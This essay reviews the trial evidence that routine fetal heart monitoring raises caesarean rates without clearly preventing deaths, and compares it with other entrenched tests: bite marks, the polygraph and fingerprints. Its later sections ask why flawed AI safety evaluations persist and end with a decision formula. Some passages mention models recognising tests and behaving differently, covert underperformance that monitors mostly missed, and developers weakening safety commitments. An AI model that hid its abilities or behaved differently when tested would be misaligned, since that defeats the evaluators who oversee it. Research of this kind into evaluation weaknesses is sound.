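Medical researchers test their methods more routinely than the courts do, and they have compared electronic fetal monitoring with a simpler alternative in a dozen randomised trials. Continuous monitoring of the baby's heartbeat in labour led to more caesareans and did not clearly prevent deaths or cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Yet nearly 90% of American women in labour have it, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG). The share was 62% in 1988 and 85% in 2002, according to *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005).

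The argument is mostly about low-risk labours. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises how ACOG generally defines them. The woman has no diabetes, high blood pressure, earlier caesarean or abnormal bleeding, the baby is growing normally, and the contractions don't need to be started or strengthened with the drug oxytocin.

### What the monitor records

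The woman usually wears a belt with two sensors. One detects the baby's heartbeat with ultrasound and the other measures the pressure of the contractions, and the machine plots both as a continuous tracing. Staff look at the baseline heart rate (normally 110 to 160 beats a minute), how much it varies, and whether it drops during or after contractions. Some drops are a sign that the baby is short of oxygen. A severe and prolonged shortage can cause brain damage or death, so staff may deliver the baby quickly by caesarean, forceps or vacuum. But the heart rate also changes when the baby sleeps and when the mother moves or takes opiates.

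The alternative is intermittent listening, in which a nurse or midwife listens to the baby's heartbeat for at least a minute with a stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device, typically every 15 minutes and then every five minutes in the second stage of labour. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017), the main review of the trials, notes that these intervals seem to be based on common sense rather than research.

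### Why it spread before any trial

Companies began selling electronic fetal monitors in the late 1960s, according to FIGO (2024), the international federation of obstetricians. Doctors hoped the monitors would prevent deaths and brain damage, especially cerebral palsy. In 1975 advocates predicted that monitoring would halve deaths in labour, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy, according to *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor* (Sartwelle and Johnston, 2018). The first randomised trial didn't appear until 1976.

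The prediction was reasonable. Doctors believed that a lack of oxygen during birth caused most cerebral palsy, and they expected a continuous recording to give earlier warning than a nurse who listened four times an hour. Later research undermined the belief about the cause. Estimates of the share of cerebral palsy that comes from oxygen loss at birth now range from under 10% to about 20%.

Sartwelle, Johnston and Arda (2017), in *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*, add that obstetricians in 1970 were used to making decisions for their patients, so they saw no need to tell women that the monitor was unproven. By the time evidence from trials had accumulated, hospitals had bought the machines and were training their staff to use them.

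### What the trials found

Alfirevic and colleagues reviewed 12 trials that compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening. In the table, a risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and the rates are rounded.

| Outcome | Women (trials) | Rate per 1,000 with listening | Rate per 1,000 with monitor | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby in or soon after labour | 33,513 (11) | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) |
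| Newborn seizures | 32,386 (9) | 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 13,252 (2) | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) |
| Caesarean | 18,861 (11) | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) |
| Forceps or vacuum birth | 18,615 (10) | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |

The halving of seizures is a real benefit, and the reviewers rated the evidence for it above the evidence for the other outcomes. Critics often leave it out. Sartwelle and colleagues, for instance, wrote that the trials showed "no benefit". According to Dakkak and colleagues, hospitals would have to monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure, and would perform about 15 extra caesareans in doing so. Nobody has established whether preventing that seizure spares the child any lasting harm. A caesarean raises the mother's risk of infection and blood clots and makes later pregnancies more dangerous.

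Results for low-risk and high-risk pregnancies were consistent with the overall figures. So the trials don't show that the monitor works better in high-risk labours, where almost everyone recommends it. They don't rule it out either, because splitting the data leaves even fewer deaths and brain injuries to compare.

A later analysis, from 2021, pooled 33 trials with 118,863 patients. Many of the trials compared different kinds of electronic monitoring with each other. ACOG reports that women whose carers listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals had 17% fewer emergency caesareans than women on the standard monitor. According to Dakkak and colleagues, the analysis found no difference in deaths, admissions to intensive care or the babies' condition just after birth.

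Defenders of the monitor correctly reply that the trials were too small to detect an effect on rare outcomes. The reviewers estimated that testing the effect on deaths would require more than 50,000 women, according to Skyscape's summary of the review. The trials of cerebral palsy were even less able to detect an effect. At three cases per 1,000, each half of the 13,252 babies would include about 20 with the condition. If oxygen loss at birth causes 10% to 20% of cases, a monitor that prevented all of those would spare two to four children, too few for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance. On these figures, monitoring could prevent at most about four cases of cerebral palsy in 6,600 births.

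Some evidence supports monitoring. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the plan for a large British trial, cites a pooled analysis in which continuous monitoring cut the odds of a death from oxygen loss in labour by 58%. But the interval around that estimate runs from 2% to 83%, and the cause of each death is a matter of judgement. ACOG also cites a study of 1.7 million American births in which babies whose mothers had the monitor were less likely to die early. Few American women now give birth without a monitor, and those who do may differ in ways that affect their babies' chances, so this study can't show that the monitor prevented deaths.

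Most of the trials date from before 1994, and only two were of high quality. The largest, in Dublin, included almost 13,000 women, all of whom had one-to-one care. A nurse with several patients may listen less reliably than the Dublin staff did, in which case the trials would overstate how well intermittent listening works. No trial compared continuous monitoring with no monitoring, so the results don't show that checking the baby's heartbeat is unnecessary.

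### Why nearly all alarms for cerebral palsy are false

*Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) compared the records of children who had moderate or severe cerebral palsy with those of randomly chosen children who didn't, all from a population of 155,636 children born in four Californian counties. Alfirevic and colleagues cite the study for a "false positive rate" as high as 99.8%, even for tracings with worrying features such as repeated late drops in heart rate. This figure is the share of alarms that are false, not the share of healthy babies who set off an alarm, and it depends heavily on how common cerebral palsy is.

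Suppose that oxygen loss in labour would cause cerebral palsy in 2 of every 10,000 babies, within the range of 1 to 4 that Sartwelle and Johnston quote from a defender of the monitor. Suppose also that the monitor flags 80% of these babies and 10% of the others. Among 100,000 labours, it flags 16 of the 20 babies in danger and 9,998 of the 99,980 who are not. Only 16 of the 10,014 alarms are correct, so more than 99.8% are false. Cutting the share of healthy babies flagged from 10% to 1% would still leave about 98% of alarms false.

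The danger is more common in high-risk labours, so a larger share of alarms is correct. But even if it were ten times as common, only about 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

These figures overstate the problem in one respect. They count an alarm as false if the baby doesn't develop cerebral palsy, even if the baby was short of oxygen and then recovered or was delivered in time. Only a comparison of outcomes with and without the monitor can show how often alarms lead to such rescues, and the two trials that measured cerebral palsy were too small to do so.

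### Why one American hospital keeps the monitor

De Vries, Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, studied a labour ward in a large academic hospital with about 4,500 births a year. Between October 2018 and July 2019, three of the researchers spent a combined 121 hours there shadowing nurses, midwives and doctors. The team also interviewed six people who influenced the ward's policy or knew it well. The policy already supported intermittent listening for low-risk women, but most of them got continuous monitoring.

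Some of the reasons were clinical. One obstetrician had cared for a woman whose baby died after staff had monitored its heartbeat by listening at intervals. She said she could help a mother recover emotionally from an unwanted caesarean, but not from a baby's death. A doctor who thinks this way may accept many unnecessary operations to avoid one death, and the trials can't prove her wrong because they don't rule out a small reduction in deaths. Staff also pointed out that the boundary between low and high risk is vague, and a nurse-midwife thought the definition of high risk kept expanding.

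Habit and training mattered too, because doctors who never learn to monitor a labour by listening can't easily choose that method or teach it. One obstetrician said her residency had never taught it. A medical student who had spent five weeks on the ward didn't know what intermittent monitoring was.

The monitor also suited the way the ward worked. Nurses could watch several tracings from a central station, cover for each other during breaks and scroll back to fill in missed records. About 40 doctors took calls for low-risk patients and worked with some 200 nurses, so a doctor often had to rely on a nurse she hardly knew, and a tracing let her check for herself. The ward required a test of about 20 minutes on the monitor before admission, and once the belt was on, leaving it there was easier than arguing for its removal.

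Staff called the fear of lawsuits "the elephant in the room", but several said it wasn't their main reason for using the monitors. One obstetrician doubted that a tracing protects anyone in court, since experts read the same tracing differently once they know the baby was harmed. Earlier research by members of the team found that courts usually side with common practice over the best evidence, which gives doctors a reason to do what their colleagues do. Patients had little influence because staff rarely asked them what they wanted.

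The ward's electronic records used to order continuous monitoring for every new patient by default. A committee of midwives, doctors and nurses changed the default to intermittent monitoring and required staff to give a reason for choosing anything else. Intermittent monitoring then became more common among suitable patients, which suggests that staff had overused continuous monitoring partly because it was convenient, rather than because they believed it was better.

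The study covers one hospital, whose staff thought that academic hospitals protect their doctors from lawsuits better than private practices can. It also can't show how much each reason contributes. Three of the five researchers are nurse-midwives. Nurse-midwives use intermittent listening more than doctors do, so these three may have been readier to see the monitor as a bad habit. But the journalist Sarah Kliff, who investigated electronic fetal monitoring for The New York Times, also found that hospitals keep using it because they fear lawsuits and for business and efficiency reasons, according to WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*.

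### Is the fault in the reading?

Schifrin (2020), in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, argues that the monitoring is sound but doctors misuse it. Since 2008, American doctors have sorted fetal heart rate tracings into three categories. Category I is normal, Category III is abnormal and calls for prompt action, and Category II is everything else. Between 70% and 80% of babies have a Category II tracing at some point in labour. Schifrin objects that Category II includes both healthy babies and babies in trouble, and that the system takes too little account of contractions and of how each baby's heart rate changes over time.

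He also thinks doctors act too late. He says they wait for signs that acid is building up in the baby's blood and then rush to rescue the baby, when they could have intervened much earlier by easing excessive contractions or changing how the mother pushes. Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026) argue similarly in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*. They accept that monitoring has produced many false positives and unnecessary caesareans, but blame an obsession with isolated heart rate patterns.

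Schifrin is at least partly right about the categories. ACOG concedes that Category II is too broad to predict much and that readers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. It also cites a study that included only 24 babies with too much acid in their blood. Category III tracings identified 12% of them, while the two most serious levels of a five-level system identified 79%.

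Better reading wouldn't necessarily save babies. A trial with 47,062 women found that computer help in interpreting the tracings didn't improve outcomes for mothers or babies. It's also unclear whether teaching staff to read tracings improves birth outcomes, according to the review *Training in the use of intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring with cardiotocography*. Neither result refutes Schifrin, because neither comes from a test of the early, preventive approach he recommends. He cites a study he co-wrote in which an alternative index predicted the chemistry of umbilical cord blood better than the three categories did. But he himself argues that the outcome that matters is how the child develops, not blood chemistry at birth.

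His defence is therefore a good reason to run a trial of his method. It does little to justify using the monitor in low-risk labours in the meantime, because ordinary staff will still be reading it the way they do now.

Several people in this dispute have a professional stake in it. Sartwelle, who works at a Houston law firm, and Johnston, a neurologist, want courts to reject tracings as junk science in cerebral palsy lawsuits. They mainly criticize Max Wiznitzer, a child neurologist who defends the monitor and has disclosed that he is paid to testify in lawsuits over newborn brain injury. They say he testified in 2015 that he spent four to five hours a week on such work. Either side could gain or lose from how judges regard the monitor, so their claims that it is worthless or well founded deserve some suspicion, though the trial results don't depend on either of them. Schifrin declares no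 financial conflict.

### What the guidelines recommend

ACOG's October 2025 guideline permits intermittent listening but does not recommend it. It says listening "may be used" for low-risk women who are not receiving oxytocin, after a discussion with the patient, and suggests that women at higher risk may be better suited to continuous monitoring. *IMproving the practice of intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate MOnitoring with cardiotocography* explains that British guidelines advise staff to offer listening to low-risk women and to reserve the monitor for labours with listed risk factors. About 60% of British labours met the criteria for continuous monitoring when researchers planned the computer trial, so most women qualified for the monitor even under this stricter rule.

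ACOG points out that in one study of babies who had suffered oxygen loss at full term, 63% of the mothers had no known risk factor before labour. This is a weaker reason to monitor everyone than it seems. If most women are low-risk, they can account for most of the cases even though each faces a very small danger, and the smaller the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

The guideline holds newer technology to a stricter standard. It recommends against routine use of two additions to the monitor, one that analyses the baby's heart signal and one that measures its blood oxygen, and against relying mainly on computers to read the tracings. If continuous monitoring were newly proposed for low-risk labours, the same standard would probably keep it out of routine use, although its supporters could point to the reduction in seizures. This suggests that it is an entrenched test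 in those labours.

The value of electronic fetal monitoring in high-risk labours is contested. Danger is more common in these labours, and a doctor who knows all the evidence might still prefer a continuous recording because periodic checks can miss a change. Doctors also have no proven replacement. Ernie Graham, an obstetrician at Johns Hopkins, calls the current system deeply flawed in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Fetal Monitoring Tool Could Reduce Unnecessary C-Sections* (2026), but his team is developing a competing tool, and hospitals will need trials to know whether it works any better.

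## What keeps unreliable tests in use, and does it apply to AI?

Bite-mark comparison, polygraph screening and routine fetal monitoring stayed in use despite evidence against them. Their histories, and research on why institutions trust tests, suggest seven causes that often work together. For AI, a cause counts as shown if there is direct evidence of it in AI testing, as plausible if the conditions for it exist but its effect is uncertain, and as unsupported if the evidence is missing or points the other way.

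### Earlier acceptance stands in for evidence

American courts admitted bite-mark evidence largely because earlier courts had. Fingerprint comparison has a similar legal history, although the science behind it is much better. *Out of the Daubert Fire and into the Fryeing Pan?*, by the criminologist Simon Cole (2008), explains how an old method can escape review. The Frye rule requires novel methods to be generally accepted in their scientific field, so courts may never ask whether a familiar one is. If a judge does ask, the judge may treat fingerprint examiners as the relevant field, and examiners accept their own method. Favourable rulings also accumulate, and in 2004 a federal appeals court said that a judge could skip the hearing on fingerprints if nobody raised a new objection.

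In a similar recent case in New Jersey, a trial judge admitted fingerprint evidence against French Lee, a burglary defendant, without a hearing, partly because the state's courts had accepted such evidence for over 100 years. No other evidence directly linked Lee to the crimes. In the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2025), Cole and others opposed what they called a "century exception" for long-used evidence. In the State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), prosecutors argued against holding a costly hearing "just to re-establish what is already known".

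The state's Supreme Court sided with the critics in June. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Chief Justice Rabner (2026) wrote that the trial judge should have assessed the method's reliability before letting the jury hear the evidence. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to hold the reliability hearing. Fingerprint comparison may well remain admissible. PCAST, the presidential science council that rejected bite marks, considered the method valid but with a substantial false positive rate. The defence cited one study with an error rate of 1 in 306 and another with 1 in 18, and a century of acceptance doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

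In AI research, popular datasets are the nearest thing to a precedent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Koch and colleagues that research was increasingly concentrated on a few of them. A few powerful institutions had supplied these datasets, and researchers had often borrowed them from other contexts. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of GLUE, a common test of language understanding that consists mostly of matching sequences of text.

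Newer evidence suggests that researchers still use old tests. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), the number of papers using MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, which all date from 2021 or earlier, rose sharply after 2023. But research on language models was also growing fast, so the share of papers using these tests may not have risen, and the tests measure knowledge and mathematics, not safety.

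Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Between Rigor and Reality* that researchers keep citing safety benchmarks and reusing their data long after the conditions in which they were validated have changed. Software libraries carry version numbers and warnings when they go out of date, but benchmarks have no equivalent. It is therefore plausible that researchers keep using a benchmark because they take its popularity as evidence that it is valid, though they may reuse the data only for convenience. This explanation is unsupported for release decisions. When Anthropic's models passed its AI research tests, the company stopped relying on those tests and didn't appeal to their record.

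### Using the test protects its user from blame

Courts tend to side with doctors who follow common practice, as De Vries and colleagues noted, so an obstetrician who stops using fetal monitors to spare patients unnecessary surgery takes a personal legal risk.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), the accounting scholar Michael Power studies a related puzzle: why auditing keeps expanding despite widespread criticism. One familiar answer is that organisations adopt practices of doubtful value because doing so makes them look legitimate. Power thinks this better explains why organisations adopt audits than why they keep them, and he looks at how they produce audit trails to explain the rest. He also says that auditing can add value, so a test that reassures outsiders isn't necessarily useless.

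There is little direct evidence from AI. Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them then working in industry. One thought that companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and that a good score mainly let a company say "oh, my product is okay". Another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety. These are the impressions of two people, whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media.

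Protection from blame is a plausible reason why AI developers keep using unreliable tests. If a model causes harm, a developer that ran the usual tests will be easier to defend than one that ran better but unusual ones. This incentive is especially clear now that a company can show it complies with EU law by following a code that calls for evaluations. But developers also publish results that expose them to blame, such as Anthropic's virology scores, which were above the company's own threshold for notable ability. The incentive will probably grow stronger if courts start treating the standard tests as proof of reasonable care.

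### Wrong results are rarely discovered

For decades, forensic examiners compared hairs under a microscope with no independent way to check their conclusions, until DNA testing provided one. *The Disregarded Necessity* (Saks, 2018) describes an FBI study that used DNA to recheck completed comparisons. In 26 of them, DNA showed that the hairs came from different people, but examiners had declared a match in nine (35%). Agreement between examiners can't replace such a check. Saks recalls a proficiency test in which every examiner gave the same wrong answer.

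Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon have the same problem. If the test wrongly flags a model as dangerous, the developer adds filters or withholds the model, so nobody learns that the unrestricted model would have been harmless. If the test misses a dangerous model, people discover the mistake only if someone uses the model in an attack and investigators trace the help back to it.

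A long period without an attack is weak evidence that the test works. Suppose a test wrongly clears a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a biological attack. The chance that the model causes no attack in five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, compared with 100% for a harmless model. Five years without an attack therefore raise the odds that the test was right by a factor of only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

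This cause has been shown to apply to weapons tests, because almost no real cases exist to compare with their scores. It is unsupported for common misbehaviour in chat, where OpenAI could check its forecasts against real conversations soon after a release and see which ones were wrong. Covert underperformance falls in between, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it but staff noticed that their work was going badly.

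### Those who depend on the test control the evidence about it

Saks argues that forensic examiners had little reason to test their own methods. Most had no training in research, and their laboratories had neither the time nor the money for it. Courts already admitted their testimony, so a study could have damaged their position but not improved it. Barry Fisher, a former director of the Los Angeles County crime laboratory, said the courts had given examiners a "free ride". Fisher expected the Supreme Court's 1999 ruling in *Kumho Tire* to end it, but was still waiting ten years later.

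AI developers have more control than forensic examiners because they own the models as well as the test results. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that more important claims face stronger demands for openness in most machine-learning research, but that the reverse is often true of safety claims about the most capable models. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, but a company may report in a few sentences that outside experts found its model gave no help with weapons, without describing the procedure they followed.

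Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 out of 100. No major developer had adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. They accept that publishing some test materials would help attackers, so they want the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to arrange confidential reviews of them. Their paper argues for a policy, and its ranking of claims by how easily others can check them is partly their own judgement.

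Companies also control the record of what they promised to test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. For 64% of material changes, the accounts left unclear what had changed, in which direction, or both. For 30%, they didn't even mention the kind of commitment involved. The accounts fell short in the first way for 70% of changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one.

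AI models did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu reviewed the results by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Anthropic does better than most at disclosing changes to its policy. Since version 2.2, it has published a copy of every revision with the changes marked.

Developers have been shown to control the evidence, but this doesn't prove that they want to keep bad tests. A crime laboratory lost little when a method was wrong, while an AI company that misjudges its own model can lose customers, face an investigation or release something dangerous. Industry participants in the study by Li and colleagues said their evaluations served real company needs and informed consequential decisions. However, outsiders often find a company's good tests as hard to inspect as its bad ones.

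### No agreed replacement exists, and a number is wanted

The National Research Council found no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph, which made it easier for security agencies to keep using it. The agencies also needed some way to sort thousands of employees. The historian Theodore Porter explains the appeal of numbers in such situations in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that quantification is a way to administer as well as to discover, because its rules restrain personal judgement. According to Standaard Boekhandel's summary of the book, this matters most where elites are weak, private negotiation is suspect and trust is scarce. On this view, an official may prefer a poor number to a good judgement because others can see how the official used the number.

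AI governance fits this description well because outsiders don't fully trust the companies and experts disagree about what should replace current practice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and note that most AI-specific standards predate such models.

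The effect is clearest in Anthropic's threshold for AI research. When its automated tests saturated, Anthropic surveyed its staff. It surveyed them again about the next model despite METR's criticism, although by then it relied mainly on other evidence. It later judged Mythos 5.2 against a numerical threshold that it had already called hard to put into practice.

This cause has been shown to matter, but the wish for a number doesn't always determine how safety is judged. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the tests it once specified in advance with written arguments. Arguments are harder for outsiders to check, though, which could deepen the distrust that Porter thinks makes people want numbers. And a weak test isn't entrenched if it stays in use because nothing better exists.

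### Old scores are needed for comparison

The historical cases provide little evidence about this cause, because a polygraph result or a bite-mark match concerns one person and nobody needs to compare it with last year's. AI developers do need such comparisons to know whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces.

A researcher who switches to a better test can no longer compare results directly with everyone who used the old one. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between versions of their models. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives the change in refusal rates since Gemini 3 Pro. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks as some of the most influential tools for coordinating AI research, because each one defines what counts as progress.

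Keeping a test fixed is often sensible, because even a small change can alter the results. When Anthropic updated only the software behind one of its virology tests, two models swapped places in the ranking. But a fixed test can stop being informative and still produce neat comparisons. In OpenAI's study of forecasting, its standard prompts about extremist content drew no unsafe answers from any model, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate of unsafe answers changed.

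That example makes the cause plausible. The count in *Silent Updates* shows that comparisons are common, but not that they keep poor tests in use. Some of those tests may be good, and OpenAI responded to the weakness of its standard prompts by developing another method and publishing how much better that method performed.

### The test is written into rules

In 1999 Congress directed the Department of Energy to expand polygraph screening to 13,000 people. Once a law requires a test, dropping it is a political decision as well as a scientific one.

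The best candidate in AI is a number that decides which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common approximation for training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

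This number is a proxy for danger and can go out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter as many in 2026. The newer model would fall well below the threshold but be no less dangerous. The number also leaves out the computation a model uses to reason through problems after release. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ exceeds this threshold but not California's.

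But training computation has advantages that few safety tests share. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't change it by recognising a test. The EU also uses its threshold to decide which developers must evaluate their models, not to judge whether those models are safe. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

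In 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues borrowed both thresholds to decide which papers their proposed standards should cover, saying they wanted "to reduce reviewer subjectivity". This reason is close to Porter's explanation of why people turn to numbers. They added a second criterion to catch small models with dangerous abilities, so they knew the threshold's main weakness. Their choice suggests that well-informed people would still adopt the threshold today, at least as part of a larger rule. The threshold is therefore an imperfect proxy but not yet an entrenched one. It would become entrenched if dangerous models regularly fell below it and the Commission neither changed it nor used its power to designate them.

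Other rules give mixed evidence. China's 2024 document sets exact pass marks for chatbots, and the officials who apply it may be slow to change them. EU and California rules refer to companies' own safety frameworks, which companies can still revise. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give the AI Office each update, and California requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu points out that neither requires a company to list every changed commitment. Writing AI tests into rules could plausibly entrench them, but the effects will take years to appear.

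### The case that the real trouble is turnover

A defender of current evaluations can accept much of this but reject the comparison with forensic science. Courts have admitted bite-mark evidence for about 50 years, and forensic dentists rarely volunteered its flaws. In AI, models can make a test useless in months, and developers often say so themselves. Anthropic used its AI research tests in February and had stopped using them for its decision by April. It also published the flaws in its test of DNA design and said it planned to drop the test. According to *Silent Updates*, xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting.

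The old tests still in use may not matter much. The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on attempts to make models misbehave, records of real use and complaints from users. If this is typical, a researcher could find dozens of outdated benchmarks, none of which determines whether a company releases a model. Five interviews are too few to show that it is, and the participants worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. But Anthropic and OpenAI also give considerable weight to evidence that public benchmarks don't provide.

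Constantly replacing tests also causes problems. Checking a test takes time, and more powerful models had come out before the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported ended. A new test has no record of successful or failed predictions, and testers may replace it before it acquires one. Developers who change tests often can also become unable to tell whether a model has improved. Institutions should keep some tests longer and check them properly if frequent replacement is the main problem, but retire tests sooner if the main problem is that old tests stay in use.

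Frequent revision doesn't guarantee improvement either, and it can accompany a gradual loss of standards. Zhu found that 75% of the changes traced between versions of safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. The coding rules raise this figure somewhat by counting a change that both weakens and strengthens a commitment as a weakening. Some of the weaker commitments may also be more honest.

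### Does the kind of test persist?

Critics can reply that even when individual tests are replaced, people keep using the same kind of test and drawing the same conclusion from it. Forensic dentists also changed their materials and methods, but they kept concluding that a bite mark on skin could identify a person.

Yu and colleagues' review of safety benchmarks partly supports this reply, because it found that fixed datasets, single isolated messages and pass/fail rates were each the norm. Replacing one of these benchmarks with another would provide new questions but leave most of the weaknesses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites research which found that the documentation for benchmark datasets often includes plenty of instructions for use but little about their shortcomings.

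The reply is weaker for release decisions. It also cannot be refuted if "kind of test" is defined broadly enough, since every new evaluation resembles an old one in some way. A fair version has to specify an inference and its known flaw. For example, evaluation awareness has made it doubtful that a model that rarely misbehaves in a test will rarely misbehave after release. But testers have changed their practice in response. Apollo Research declined to treat GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment, and OpenAI began replaying real conversations because its usual prompts were a poor guide to ordinary use.

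Even where the same kind of test persists, the cause may be a low standard for adopting tests rather than entrenchment. Bite-mark comparison counts as entrenched because judges kept admitting it even though it fails the standard that the Supreme Court set in 1993 for both old and new methods. AI researchers, however, keep accepting new benchmarks with the same weaknesses as the old ones, so those weaknesses evidently don't keep a test from being adopted. Retiring old benchmarks faster would do little good while their replacements only have to meet the same low standard.

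## Is a flawed safety test better than none?

Defenders of imperfect tests argue that even a poor test leads to better decisions than no test. If that is true, a low standard for new tests would matter less. They reason that someone has to decide about each model anyway, that weak evidence is better than none, and that people can correct a test's results if they know in which direction it errs.

### The case for imperfect tests

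*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed. A developer with a finished model is in a similar position, though it can always hold the model back without running a test.

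In theory, people who know how weak a test is can't expect to lose by having its result, because they can give it little weight. But some results are too weak to matter much. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate. Suppose testers send the model 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and get no harmful answers. If the higher rate is 1%, this result cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and at 0.01% the odds barely change. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms but provide far too little evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

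The argument about correcting errors mostly concerns capability tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, so protections have to cover more than the abilities the model has shown. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative safety margins for the same reason. Several companies did something similar in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. They released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

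However, knowing the direction of an error doesn't reveal its size, so nobody knows how big the margin should be. Margins can also be too large. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. For behaviour tests, even the direction of the error is uncertain, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual.

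### A formula for the decision

Let *p* be the chance, before any test, that a model is dangerous. As before, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* is the cost of holding back a safe one, including the benefits its users miss. To keep things simple, assume that releasing a safe model and holding back a dangerous one cost nothing. The developer then has three options:

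| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | *p* × *L* |
| Always hold back | (1 − *p*) × *C* |
| Release only if the model passes | (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *C* |

Testing beats releasing untested when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of its false alarms:

*s* × *p* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *C*

Testing beats always holding back when the value of the safe models it clears is greater than the harm from the dangerous models it misses:

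(1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*) × *C* > (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*

Together, the two conditions give the range in which a test is worth using:

*f* / *s* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*L* / *C*] < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*)

The middle term is the odds that the model is dangerous, multiplied by how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Whatever the test shows, the developer should release the model if this term is below the range and hold it back if the term is above. If *s* equals *f*, as it does for a saturated test, both ends of the range are 1 and the test is never worth using.

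High sensitivity alone doesn't make a pass reassuring. If a test flags a share *s* of dangerous models and a share *f* of safe ones, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*). A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value when a model passes. If it flags 85% of safe models instead, a pass cuts the odds only to two thirds. Kaur makes this point about attacks on models' safeguards. Testers usually report how often an attack succeeds, but a failed attack is reassuring only if the same attack would have succeeded more often against a less safe model.

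The formula leaves out the cost of the test, which can be high. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. That is far less than the damage from a major cyberattack, but a lot for a small testing organisation.

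### An illustrative example

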